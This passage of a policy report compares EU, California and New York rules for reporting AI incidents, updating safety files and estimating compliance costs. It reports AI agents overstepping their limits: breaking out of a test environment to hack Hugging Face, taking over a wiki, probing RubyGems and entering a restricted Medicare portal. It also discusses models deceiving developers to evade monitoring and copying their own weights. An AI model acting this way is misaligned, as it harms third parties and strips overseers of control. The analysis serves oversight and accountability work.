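- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

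Fischer and Presta write that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. They conclude that no case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly met it.

| Event | EU, under the Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights, and nobody is hurt. | Yes | No |
| Someone steals the weights and uses them in an attack that injures a person. | Yes | Yes |
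| A model hacks another company without being told to, and nobody is hurt. | Yes, if the breach is serious | In most cases, only if the damage exceeds $1 billion |
| A criminal uses a model to cause serious, irreversible damage to a power grid, and nobody is hurt. | Yes | Probably not, because a person directed the attack |
| A chatbot's advice contributes to one person's death. | Yes | No, unless the developer had lost control of the model |
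| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, but causes no harm. | Not by itself | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The last row is the one case where the American definition is wider.

California might also require a developer to report that a model copied out its own weights, even if no one was injured. The model would have evaded its developer's control, and SB 53 counts the loss of intangible property, so weights worth more than $1 billion could meet the damage threshold. This reading is hard to defend if the developer still has a copy.

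### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a case where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. For example, an intruder might reach the server that holds the weights, but staff disconnect the server before any copying starts.

A near miss alone doesn't oblige a developer to file a report, but the developer must consider near misses when identifying risks. A serious enough near miss can be a reason to reassess the framework or revise the Model Report. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act never mentions near misses, so signatories have to track more than the Act requires them to report.

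The Code's preamble also explains why developers need to keep records before anything goes wrong. The relevant information is often scattered across the company and may have been lost or overwritten by the time anyone notices the incident. For an AI agent, useful records include its instructions, the tools it used, its written reasoning and the model version.

A near-miss log should record the date, the model, what happened, what could have happened and what prevented it. The last item matters most. If a safeguard worked as planned, the near miss is partly good news, but if only luck prevented an incident, the developer should respond almost as it would to a real one.

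### The deadlines

| Regime | Type of incident | First report due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Updates at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| EU | Serious cybersecurity breach, including weight theft | 5 days | Same |
| EU | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights law | 15 days | Same |
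| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An amended report is optional |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | – |

The EU gives developers longer to report a death than a cyberattack. This is probably because an attack can spread while the developer investigates, so other potential victims need an early warning.

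The EU deadlines run from when the developer knows, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved, so it can't delay its first report until it is certain. California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. Kodama and Chen list New York's 72-hour deadline as one of the main differences between the California and New York laws, which are otherwise similar.

### A weight theft, dated through all three regimes

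Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest model. Nobody has been hurt, and the model played no part in the theft.

In the EU, the theft is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the first report is due within five days, by Saturday 6 March. The Code uses "business days" for some other deadlines but "days" for this one, so the developer shouldn't assume it can wait until Monday. It files on Friday 5 March. The first update is then due by Friday 2 April.

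The developer resolves the incident on Monday 19 April, so the final report is due by Friday 18 June. The incident can count as resolved even if the developer hasn't recovered the weights, because the Code requires it to repair the harm only "if possible". It must also assess and reduce the remaining systemic risk.

The developer doesn't have to report the theft in California or New York, because it meets none of the four tests. The theft has injured nobody, no catastrophic risk has materialized, the developer hasn't lost control of a model in a way that hurt someone, and the model didn't deceive anyone.

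Suppose the developer then learns, at 9 a.m. on Wednesday 10 March, that criminals have used the stolen model to attack a clinic, injuring a patient. The theft has now resulted in bodily injury, so it qualifies in both states.

| Regime | Theft alone, discovered on 1 March | Injury, discovered on 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| EU | By Saturday 6 March | By Monday 15 March, because the attack on the clinic is itself a serious cybersecurity breach, or by Friday 12 March if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure |
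| California | No report due | By Thursday 25 March, or by 9 a.m. on Thursday 11 March if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York | No report due | By 9 a.m. on Saturday 13 March |

The state dates are right only if the reporting period starts when the developer learned of the injury. If it started with the theft, New York's deadline would have passed on 4 March, six days before there was anything to report. Counting from the injury therefore makes more sense, but the developer can avoid the argument by filing in both states on 10 March.

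SB 53 also has a gap, because its 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and the theft of model weights isn't one until someone is hurt. If the developer had learned on 2 March that the thieves were about to attack a hospital, the statute might not have required a warning, though the developer should still call the police.

### The nine items of an EU report

The first EU report must cover items 1 to 7 below, and the final report must cover all nine. If the developer doesn't yet know something, it must say so in the report. The table shows both reports on the theft, in the version of the story where nobody is hurt.

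| Item | First report, 5 March | Final report, 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Ended on 1 March at 9:40 a.m., when we closed the account. We do not know when it started. | 26 February, 10:10 p.m., to 1 March, 9:40 a.m. |
| 2. Harm and victims | We know of no injuries. We do not know who has the weights. | We know of no injuries or attacks. We have not recovered the weights. |
| 3. Chain of events | Someone copied the weights through a contractor's account. We do not know how they got access to it. | The contractor left on 2 February, but the account stayed open. An intruder began using it on 26 February. Our system sent an alert that night, which nobody read until Monday. |
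| 4. Model involved | The version of 15 February | The same. We have confirmed that the intruder took no other version. |
| 5. Evidence available | Server logs since 12 February. We are restoring older logs from a backup. | Complete logs since 1 January, and an outside investigator's report |
| 6. The developer's response | We closed the account, changed all passwords and told the police. | We also closed 11 other unused accounts, and staff now read alerts day and night. |
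| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | None yet | Ask other developers to check their former contractors' accounts. |
| 8. Root cause | Not yet known | No output of the model contributed. The personnel system does not tell the security team when a contract ends, and nobody was responsible for closing accounts. |
| 9. Related patterns | Not yet checked | Two near misses. On 3 and 17 February, we blocked attempts to log in to other former contractors' accounts. |

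The first report is useful despite its gaps, because the AI Office learns from it that unknown people have the weights and what the developer is doing about it. The gaps also show what the developer still has to find out.

In the final report, "someone misused a contractor's account" would describe how this theft happened but not why it was possible. Knowing the root cause lets the developer identify a repair that an auditor can test by comparing the list of ended contracts with the list of open accounts. The developer found the near miss of 3 February only because it had backed up its older logs.

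The Commission's template for these reports dates from 4 November 2025, and its fields match the information the Code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* suggests that the template lacks a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The developer should state this at the top of the report, with the date of the previous report.

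The Commission's separate draft guidance on serious incidents under Article 73 of the Act is easy to confuse with these rules. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that the guidance is for high-risk AI systems and doesn't cover reports on general-purpose models.

### California's four items

SB 53 requires California's reporting form to include only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. For the version of the story with the injured patient, a complete report might read:

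> Date: Theft from 26 February to 1 March 2027; injury on 9 March.
> Why it qualifies: The theft of a frontier model's weights resulted in bodily injury.
> What happened: An intruder copied our model's weights. Criminals then used the model to attack a clinic's computers, which delayed a patient's treatment and injured the patient.
> Internal use: No.

This would meet the statute's minimum, but the state wouldn't learn why the theft was possible or whether it could happen again. The developer may file an amended report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to. A developer that has written the EU report can easily add the root cause and response from that report to the California description.

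### OpenAI's published cases

Most of the events that companies have disclosed this year fit none of these definitions. In May, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code has no deadline for this kind of event. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and filling a dormant website with messages is unlikely to count as serious harm to property.

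OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before they said anything publicly, according to a Reuters report that Hennis cites. On 16 September, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out which cases it will disclose, how the process works and what each report will include. It also released six reports on "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, that the company was introducing a new internal process for staff to report safety issues.

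The framework is voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events" and that legislators should expand them. Fortune later reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June.

Publishing 19 cases is much better than publishing none, but readers can't calculate a rate from them, just as they can't from Anthropic's report on misuse. They would need to know how many agent runs the company searched and how many cases it found but didn't publish. A developer could add both figures without revealing anything sensitive.

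Public accounts are also often too short to judge. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources and warns that many give very limited information, which makes them harder to grade and interpret. But 21 of those cases came from Anthropic's system cards and three from OpenAI, so this is a criticism of the wider industry.

OpenAI gave a fuller account of its most serious known incident, in which agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report and let METR investigate. It also notified the AI Office, although Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act's definition covers the hack.

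OpenAI's reporting of two other incidents is less clear. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report on RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026).

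News reports conflict over whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Brussels Times' story about the wiki, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Hennis took this to mean a report on the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face hack but not the wiki. Euractiv is probably right, because it distinguishes between the two incidents, while the spokesman may have been referring to the Hugging Face report.

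If so, OpenAI reported only the worst of the three, and Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting the duty to report narrowly. The Code is meant to discourage this by stating that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing", but act legal wonders whether that principle will hold in practice. OpenAI still faced further questions after reporting the Hugging Face hack, but not reporting RubyGems also led to questions, along with worse publicity.

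### The Medicare breach

On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

OpenAI didn't know about the breach for much of that time. Fischer and Presta report that the company waited a month after discovering it, then emailed a general public inbox. Under the EU's five-day rule, a first report would have been due in about mid-August. California's definition would not have required one, since there is no sign that anyone was hurt.

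Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September and said that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). The government may have been slow too, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) covers when it became aware of the breach, what happened and what it is changing. OpenAI admits that models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and says "We also should have handled our response better." Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) adds that the model was for internal use only and didn't have the same safeguards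 as OpenAI's public products.

The notice's main faults were that it came too late and went to the wrong place. OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The EU's incomplete first reports are meant to prevent this kind of delay. A list of emergency contacts, checked every few months, would help developers send notices to the right place. It should give a named person and a phone number for each authority, even in countries where the developer has no legal duty to report.

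OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patient or client records. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reports that the agent accessed "public and non-public files", which is consistent with OpenAI's statement if the non-public files contained only statistics. The value of that statement as reassurance depends on which logs OpenAI searched and whether they were complete, so anyone who reports "no evidence" should always state both.

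The delay before discovery also sets a minimum for how long developers should keep such logs. A developer that deleted its agents' logs after 30 days would have lost the records from 18 June on 18 July, several weeks before OpenAI found the breach.

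## Keeping the file current: update triggers and version history

An incident often shows that the safety file was wrong about something, so the developer has to correct the file as well as report the incident. Smaller changes, such as giving the model a new tool, can also make the file wrong. Under Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's Code of Practice, a developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for going ahead.

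### What forces an update

The Code gives five examples of such grounds, shown here with invented events for the ransomware model.

| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer listed in its justification has come true. | An attack on the cyber filter has worked for more than seven days. |
| The model has changed or will change, through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. | The developer adds a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. |
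| People use the model differently. | An IT firm connects it to the computers of 3,000 clients. |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one. | A gang uses a competitor's similar model to break into a hospital. |
| Better tests, or new evidence, suggest that the assessment was wrong. | A new testing method raises the model's success on the simulated networks from 28% to 36%. |

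Because the fourth ground includes similar models, a developer needs to follow other companies' incidents too.

If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. For other events, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" without giving a number. The developer must then give the AI Office the update within five business days of approving it, so it could delay approval for weeks without missing a deadline. A developer can prevent this by setting its own limit in its framework, such as 15 business days from discovery to approval.

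Developers also need a way to notice that a model has changed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the template mentioned earlier, suggests running quick tests at set points, including at each doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), at the end of each later training phase, and before the model gets new tools or more teams can use it.

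### The calendar

Some duties apply even if nothing seems to have gone wrong.

| Document | Duty | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | Send an update, if the model is among the developer's most capable on the market | At least every six months |
| EU framework | Assess whether it is still adequate and whether the company has followed it | Every 12 months from a model's release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt either |
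| California framework | Review it, and update it as appropriate | At least once a year |
| California framework | Publish any material change, with a justification | Within 30 days |

The developer can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the developer has identified. None of these exceptions applies to an update triggered by an event.

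The second exception depends on a release date that may slip. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. A developer that had skipped an update because a better model was three weeks away would be overdue after such a pause, so it should have a draft update ready.

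For the EU's yearly assessment, the developer must record each time it failed to follow its framework, and why. Anthropic published a similar review in October 2024. The company admitted four shortfalls, including finishing one round of tests three days late and omitting some basic elicitation techniques from other tests. It judged that all four posed minimal risk.

AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 does not define a "material" change to a framework. A sensible rule is to count as material any change to a threshold, safeguard, deadline or decision-maker. Publishing the new version on the day it takes effect is safer than using the full 30 days allowed, because during any delay staff would be following a framework that the public can't see.

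### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

When a developer releases a small model that is less dangerous than one it has already assessed, the Code reduces the work by letting the developer compare the new model with a "safe reference model".

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, with its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well, which in practice usually means having built it, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

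The new model then has to pass three tests for each risk:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause that harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, would materially raise the risk.

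The talk *The EU Code of Practice*, on FAR.AI's website, gives the example of a developer training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it can rely on the comparison with Opus when assessing Sonnet. But Sonnet could fail the third test, despite its lower scores, if it refused fewer dangerous requests.

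A model that passes does not need external testing for that risk, but the developer must still write a Model Report and explain in it why both models meet the criteria.

The benchmark comparison is unreliable when the test is small. Suppose the reference model breaks into 11 of 40 simulated networks and the new one breaks into 10. If the two runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the new model's success rate relative to the reference runs from 22 percentage points lower to 17 points higher, so the new model could easily be better at hacking. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 590 networks. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to cover such errors, so a developer with a small test should look for a clear gap in scores.

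A model released after July 2025 can serve as a reference only if it has been through the full assessment itself, so one assessed through the shortcut shouldn't qualify. Otherwise, a developer could compare each model with the last, and a series of small increases in risk might add up to a large one. If a reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

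### When is a model "substantially modified"?

SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a model is "substantially modified", but doesn't define the term. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model meets that description, so it effectively sets its own threshold and then has to follow it.

A framework that promises a report after "significant changes" gives an auditor nothing to check. This invented rule is more useful:

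> We treat a model as substantially modified if, compared with the version in our last transparency report, its score on any dangerous-capability test has risen by at least 5 percentage points, it can use a type of tool that the report did not cover, or we have weakened a safeguard that the release decision depended on.

Comparing each version with the last *reported* one detects gradual increases. If the developer instead compared each version with the one before, six updates could add 4 points each, or 24 in total, without triggering a report.

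The EU defines a new model differently. Under the Commission's guidelines, quoted in METR's template, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training on broad data, and anything the developer later builds from that run is still the same model. A developer could therefore sell two products from the same run under different names and need only an updated Model Report for the second, while California might treat the second as a new model.

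### Four models in seven weeks

Suppose a developer releases four models in seven weeks. Under these definitions, the right document for each release depends on how the developer made that model.

| If the release was... | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| a model from a new pre-training run | New Model Report | New transparency report |
| an existing model with further training that made it materially more capable | Updated Model Report, finished before release | New transparency report, if the developer's framework counts the change as substantial or the result as a new model |
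| a smaller model from its own run, no riskier than one already assessed | New Model Report, with less testing | New transparency report, if training took more than 10^26 operations |
| an existing model at a lower price, with the same abilities and safeguards | Neither | Neither |

The smaller model needs an EU report only if it is itself a model with systemic risk.

If the third model scores far above the second on a general index of abilities, it almost certainly needs a new report or an update. The index doesn't measure dangerous abilities directly, but a large rise makes it hard to argue that nothing material has changed. An update is enough if both models came from the same pre-training run.

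The developer may first open the third model only to selected users. Under California law, this counts as deployment if they use the model for their own work, but not if they have access mainly to test it.

Frequent releases also leave less time for testing and reporting. Testing four models externally for 20 business days each, one after another, would take 16 weeks, so a company on this schedule has to test several at once or rely on earlier results. The Code's extension for late reports lasts 15 business days. If the third model goes on the EU market three weeks before the fourth and the developer uses the whole extension, the full report on the third is due the day the fourth comes out (ignoring public holidays). Customers could then be using the fourth model before the AI Office has read the report on the third.

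### A changelog entry

The Code requires every update to a framework or Model Report to include a changelog that gives the version number, the date, and how and why the document changed. This invented entry records the ransomware model's new debugger. A reader would learn almost nothing from the entry next to it.

| Field | Useless | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "Latest" | 1.1, replacing 1.0 |
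| Date | "June" | Approved on 1 June 2027. The debugger becomes available on 3 June. |
| Change | "Revised the cyber section" | In the cautious estimate, the added chance that the model gives a group a working way in rises from 10% to 12%. |
| Reason | "To reflect new information" | The debugger helps the model find flaws. |
| Evidence | – | With the debugger, the model broke into 31% of the simulated networks on 20 May, up from 28%. Annex D has the transcripts. |
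| Approver | – | The chief executive, on the advice of the head of safety |
| Conclusions affected | "None" | The annual chance of an attack costing over $1 billion rises from 0.16% to 0.19%. This is still below our limit of 0.2%, but we will now reopen the decision above 20 groups a year instead of 25. |

The last field is the easiest to neglect. An increase from 10% to 12% uses up most of the remaining room under the limit, even though it looks harmless. The developer expects 20 groups a year, so if attempts are independent, the chance of having to reopen the decision rises from about 11% to 44%. An executive who saw only the new risk figure might approve the debugger without realising this.

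The debugger also counts as a new type of tool under the rule for substantial modifications above, so the transparency report California requires is due by 3 June.

### How Anthropic's framework changed

A changelog lets readers follow a company's promises over several years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, and its changelog goes back to the first version of September 2023. The policy is voluntary. Anthropic uses separate documents to comply with laws such as SB 53, so California's 30-day rule applies to those documents, not to the policy.

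The table shows some of the main changes. The labels in the third column are judgements, and Anthropic would dispute some of them.

| Version | Change | Effect | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A longer maximum interval between full assessments: six months instead of three | Weakened | Three months led teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A new threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Strengthened | Such a model could cause advances too fast to assess. |
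| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Dropped | Capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more unconditional promise to hold back a model that lacks adequate safeguards | Dropped | A lone pause could let less careful developers set the pace. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | Strengthened | More transparency and accountability |
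| 3.2, April 2026 | The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Strengthened | None given in the changelog |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports for at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Weakened | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows. |

Version 3.0, the biggest change, has one of the least detailed entries in the changelog, which calls it only "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a blog post. A single amended footnote in version 2.2 gets a full paragraph. Anthropic's version page offers a redline, a copy with every alteration marked, for that footnote and for each revision since 3.0, but not for 3.0 itself, so readers have to compare the old and new texts themselves.

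Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless measures keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

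Anthropic argues that overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, it would lose influence and the ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe. This is a serious argument, but every other developer can make it too. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so the promise was still untested when the company gave it up.

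Some conditional promises remain. For example, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell whether such a condition applies, so these promises may rarely constrain it.

Critics have also questioned how Anthropic handles thresholds. thezvi argues that a company needs much stronger reasons to loosen a rule when an event is pending. Version 3.4 changed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic now explains that a model would not meet the threshold if AI only kept progress steady while other factors slowed it, because progress might well continue without accelerating. The change took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report. METR later thought it plausible that the models of that date had already crossed the threshold.

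The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the rule in July to avoid crossing the threshold, though it looks bad. The company had already revised the wording in April and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In November it declared that it had met the threshold, so the July change did not protect it for long.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a better model for other developers than the entry for version 3.0. It keeps the original wording and target date of each goal that Anthropic has completed or meaningfully changed. For example, the page shows that Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for matching bug bounty participants with its own attack tests, had "moderate confidence" of success and finished on 6 October. If Anthropic had kept only the latest goals, readers couldn't easily check whether it had made the target easier.

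The November pause complicates the case against version 3.0, because Anthropic held back models though no rule required it to. It had stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also published in November, Amodei (2026) writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Anthropic has shown that it is willing. But its policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as the latest, so the company could end the pause without changing its policy or adding a line to the changelog.

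## Which parts are most burdensome

Companies often cite the cost of producing and updating safety documents when they oppose reporting laws. No developer appears to have published the hours it spends on each part of these documents, so any ranking relies on rough estimates and judgement. The evidence suggests that testing adds the most work for a company that releases models often, and writing the documents adds much less.

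### Four costs in one entry

The entry for the cyber filter in the ransomware example involved four burdens. Outside teams made 30 attempts to beat the filter, at up to 40 hours each, so the safety work could have taken up to 1,200 hours. Writing the entry might take a day. Legal and security review might take another day, because someone has to check every statement and decide what to leave out of the public version. The fourth burden is the risk created by the entry's confidential annex, which describes weaknesses in the filter that a thief could exploit and a plaintiff could use in court.

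*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) distinguishes administrative costs, such as paperwork, from substantive costs, such as re-engineering a product to meet a standard. Documentation laws seem to impose mainly administrative costs, but they also cause some extra safety work, because a developer has to run a test before it can report the results.

The table gives a judgement of which cost is largest for each part of the file.

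| Part of the file | Largest cost | When it recurs | Would the developer bear it without the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and versions | Writing | Every release | Mostly, because customers need the same facts |
| Capabilities and limits | Exposure, through forecasts of future models | Every release and many updates | The measurements yes, the forecasts for regulators no |
| Risk assessment | Safety work, mostly by senior staff | Every release, and every quarter for internal use | Partly |
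| Test results | Safety work | Every release | Most internal tests, but less external testing |
| Safety mitigations and monitoring | Safety work | Constantly | Mostly, because misuse harms the company too |
| Security | Safety work | Constantly | Mostly, because the weights are valuable |
| External reviews and compliance records | Legal and security review | Every release, and every year for audits | Very little |
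| Incidents | Exposure | Every incident | The investigation yes, most of the reports no |
| Updates | Writing | Every material change | Partly |

The difference between the total cost and the cost the law adds is clearest for security. A developer might employ hundreds of people to protect its models, but it would need most of them even without the law.

The last column is the most uncertain. The leading developers used to write many of these documents voluntarily, but they were free to cut back, as Anthropic did when it lengthened the interval between its full assessments. A law that adds little burden for a careful company today could add much more later if competition would otherwise have led the company to do less.

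### A cost model from 2023

The most detailed estimate of the cost of EU rules is the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, published while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The nonprofit estimated the cost of complying with the strictest text then under discussion, the European Parliament's proposed Article 28b, and tried to count only work beyond what developers already did.

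| Operations used in training | Internal evaluations | External evaluations | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | 0.07% |

The figure for internal evaluations is the pay of three extra operations and legal officers and two extra research scientists for 3 to 5.3 months. The Future Society estimated the cost of external evaluations by consulting experts and looking at prices in comparable industries. It also assumed that each model would fail its first external evaluation and need a second.

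The cost estimate for documentation and quality management is the same for every model and comes from a 2021 European Commission study of high-risk AI systems. Technical documentation accounts for €20,000 to €30,000 of it. The other €330,000 or so pays for a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to ensure and record its compliance. Evaluations make up about three quarters of the total cost for the largest model, and technical documents only about 2%.

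The Future Society called these compliance costs "negligible" compared with the investment in a model. But it included the full price of the chips in that investment, even though a developer can use them for several models. If only a quarter of the hardware cost were counted toward the largest model, compliance would cost 0.26% of the investment instead of 0.07%, which is still small.

The cost looks larger as a share of labour costs. For GPT-4, the total of about €1 million is 2.5% of the year's labour costs in the same analysis. By comparison, O'Keefe and Frazier cite research finding that an average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on all its regulatory tasks.

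The Future Society described its calculations as back-of-the-envelope, and they are now out of date because the final Act replaced Article 28b with different rules. The estimate also leaves out incident reports, later updates, security and the cost of delaying a release. The organisation wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to produce a low estimate, although some of its assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries, pushed the figure up.

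### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on large training runs and computing clusters. In the Paperwork Reduction Act section of its Federal Register notice (2024), the department estimated the total burden on new respondents at 5,000 hours a year, but did not explain how it got that figure. It thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds.

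Divided among 15 companies, the department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year would be 333 hours each, or about 83 hours per quarterly report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) treated 333 hours as the department's maximum for each company, but it is the lowest average consistent with the estimate. If only five companies had to report, they would average 1,000 hours each.

The Chamber surveyed its members and concluded that the estimate was too low. It argued that each report would need work from the people who run the computers, build and test the models, forecast customers' demand and give legal advice. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, wrote that the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work. Neither group gave a figure of its own. The need for coordination is plausible, but both groups were arguing for fewer reports. The Chamber also did not publish its survey's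 questions, sample size or results.

The department could have produced a better estimate. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the department had sent some companies a similar survey in January 2024 and could have asked them how long their answers took. LawAI adds that the department could also have asked about topics not listed in the rule, which would have made the hours hard to predict.

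The proposal apparently never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as not finalised, based on a copy from November 2024. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the executive order behind it is no longer in force.

The two estimates are compatible because the department was counting the hours needed to report information, while most of The Future Society's estimate was for tests. They also roughly agree on the cost of writing. At The Future Society's rate of about €104 an hour for operations and legal staff, the department's 333 hours would cost about €35,000 a year. The Future Society allowed €20,000 to €30,000 per model for technical documentation, though both figures are guesses.

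A blogger later tested the official estimates for the Commerce proposal and two of California's privacy rules by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. The models' cost estimates were generally much higher than the official ones. For one of the privacy rules, Claude's and Grok's estimates were about ten times higher.

This is weak evidence, because the models had no timesheets to work from and may have repeated what companies say in consultations. But official estimates are often unreliable too. In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that one paperwork estimate was as much as $270 million too low and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

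### What page counts can show

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute counted the pages that developers devoted to different topics in their model documents. Some topics overlap, so the page counts can't simply be added up.

| Document | Total pages | General safety tests | Severe-risk tests | External tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 122 | 10.5 | 36 | 2 |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 7 | 16 | 5 |
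| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 2 | 1 | – |

Tests for severe risks took up about half of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind documents and 30% of Anthropic's. Anthropic also included a 29-page assessment of Claude's alignment and published a separate 25-page report on its safeguards. The institute found no safety tests in DeepSeek's report on R1 and no relevant model card for xAI's Grok 3.

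These counts support the view that test results are the longest part of a public file, but they measure effort poorly. Anthropic's pages on biological and chemical weapons include a trial of how much Claude could help people acquire a biological weapon, which probably took far more work per page than an automated quiz. Developers also emphasise different topics. Anthropic wrote about 16 pages on biological, chemical and similar weapons and seven on cyber offence, while OpenAI wrote about four pages on biology and eight on cyber.

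The page counts are also old. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is longer than any of these documents. Only the companies and the AI Office know how long a confidential Model Report is.

A developer could produce better evidence with little effort by having its staff record their hours under the nine headings for a single release. The developer should record time spent on safety work, writing and review separately, and note which work it would have done anyway.

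### A ranking

This ranking covers only the burden that the laws add for a large developer that releases several models a year. Each percentage is a rough judgement of how likely the part is to belong within one place of its rank.

1. Test results (80%). Each release needs new tests, and outside testers need staff support and weeks of access.
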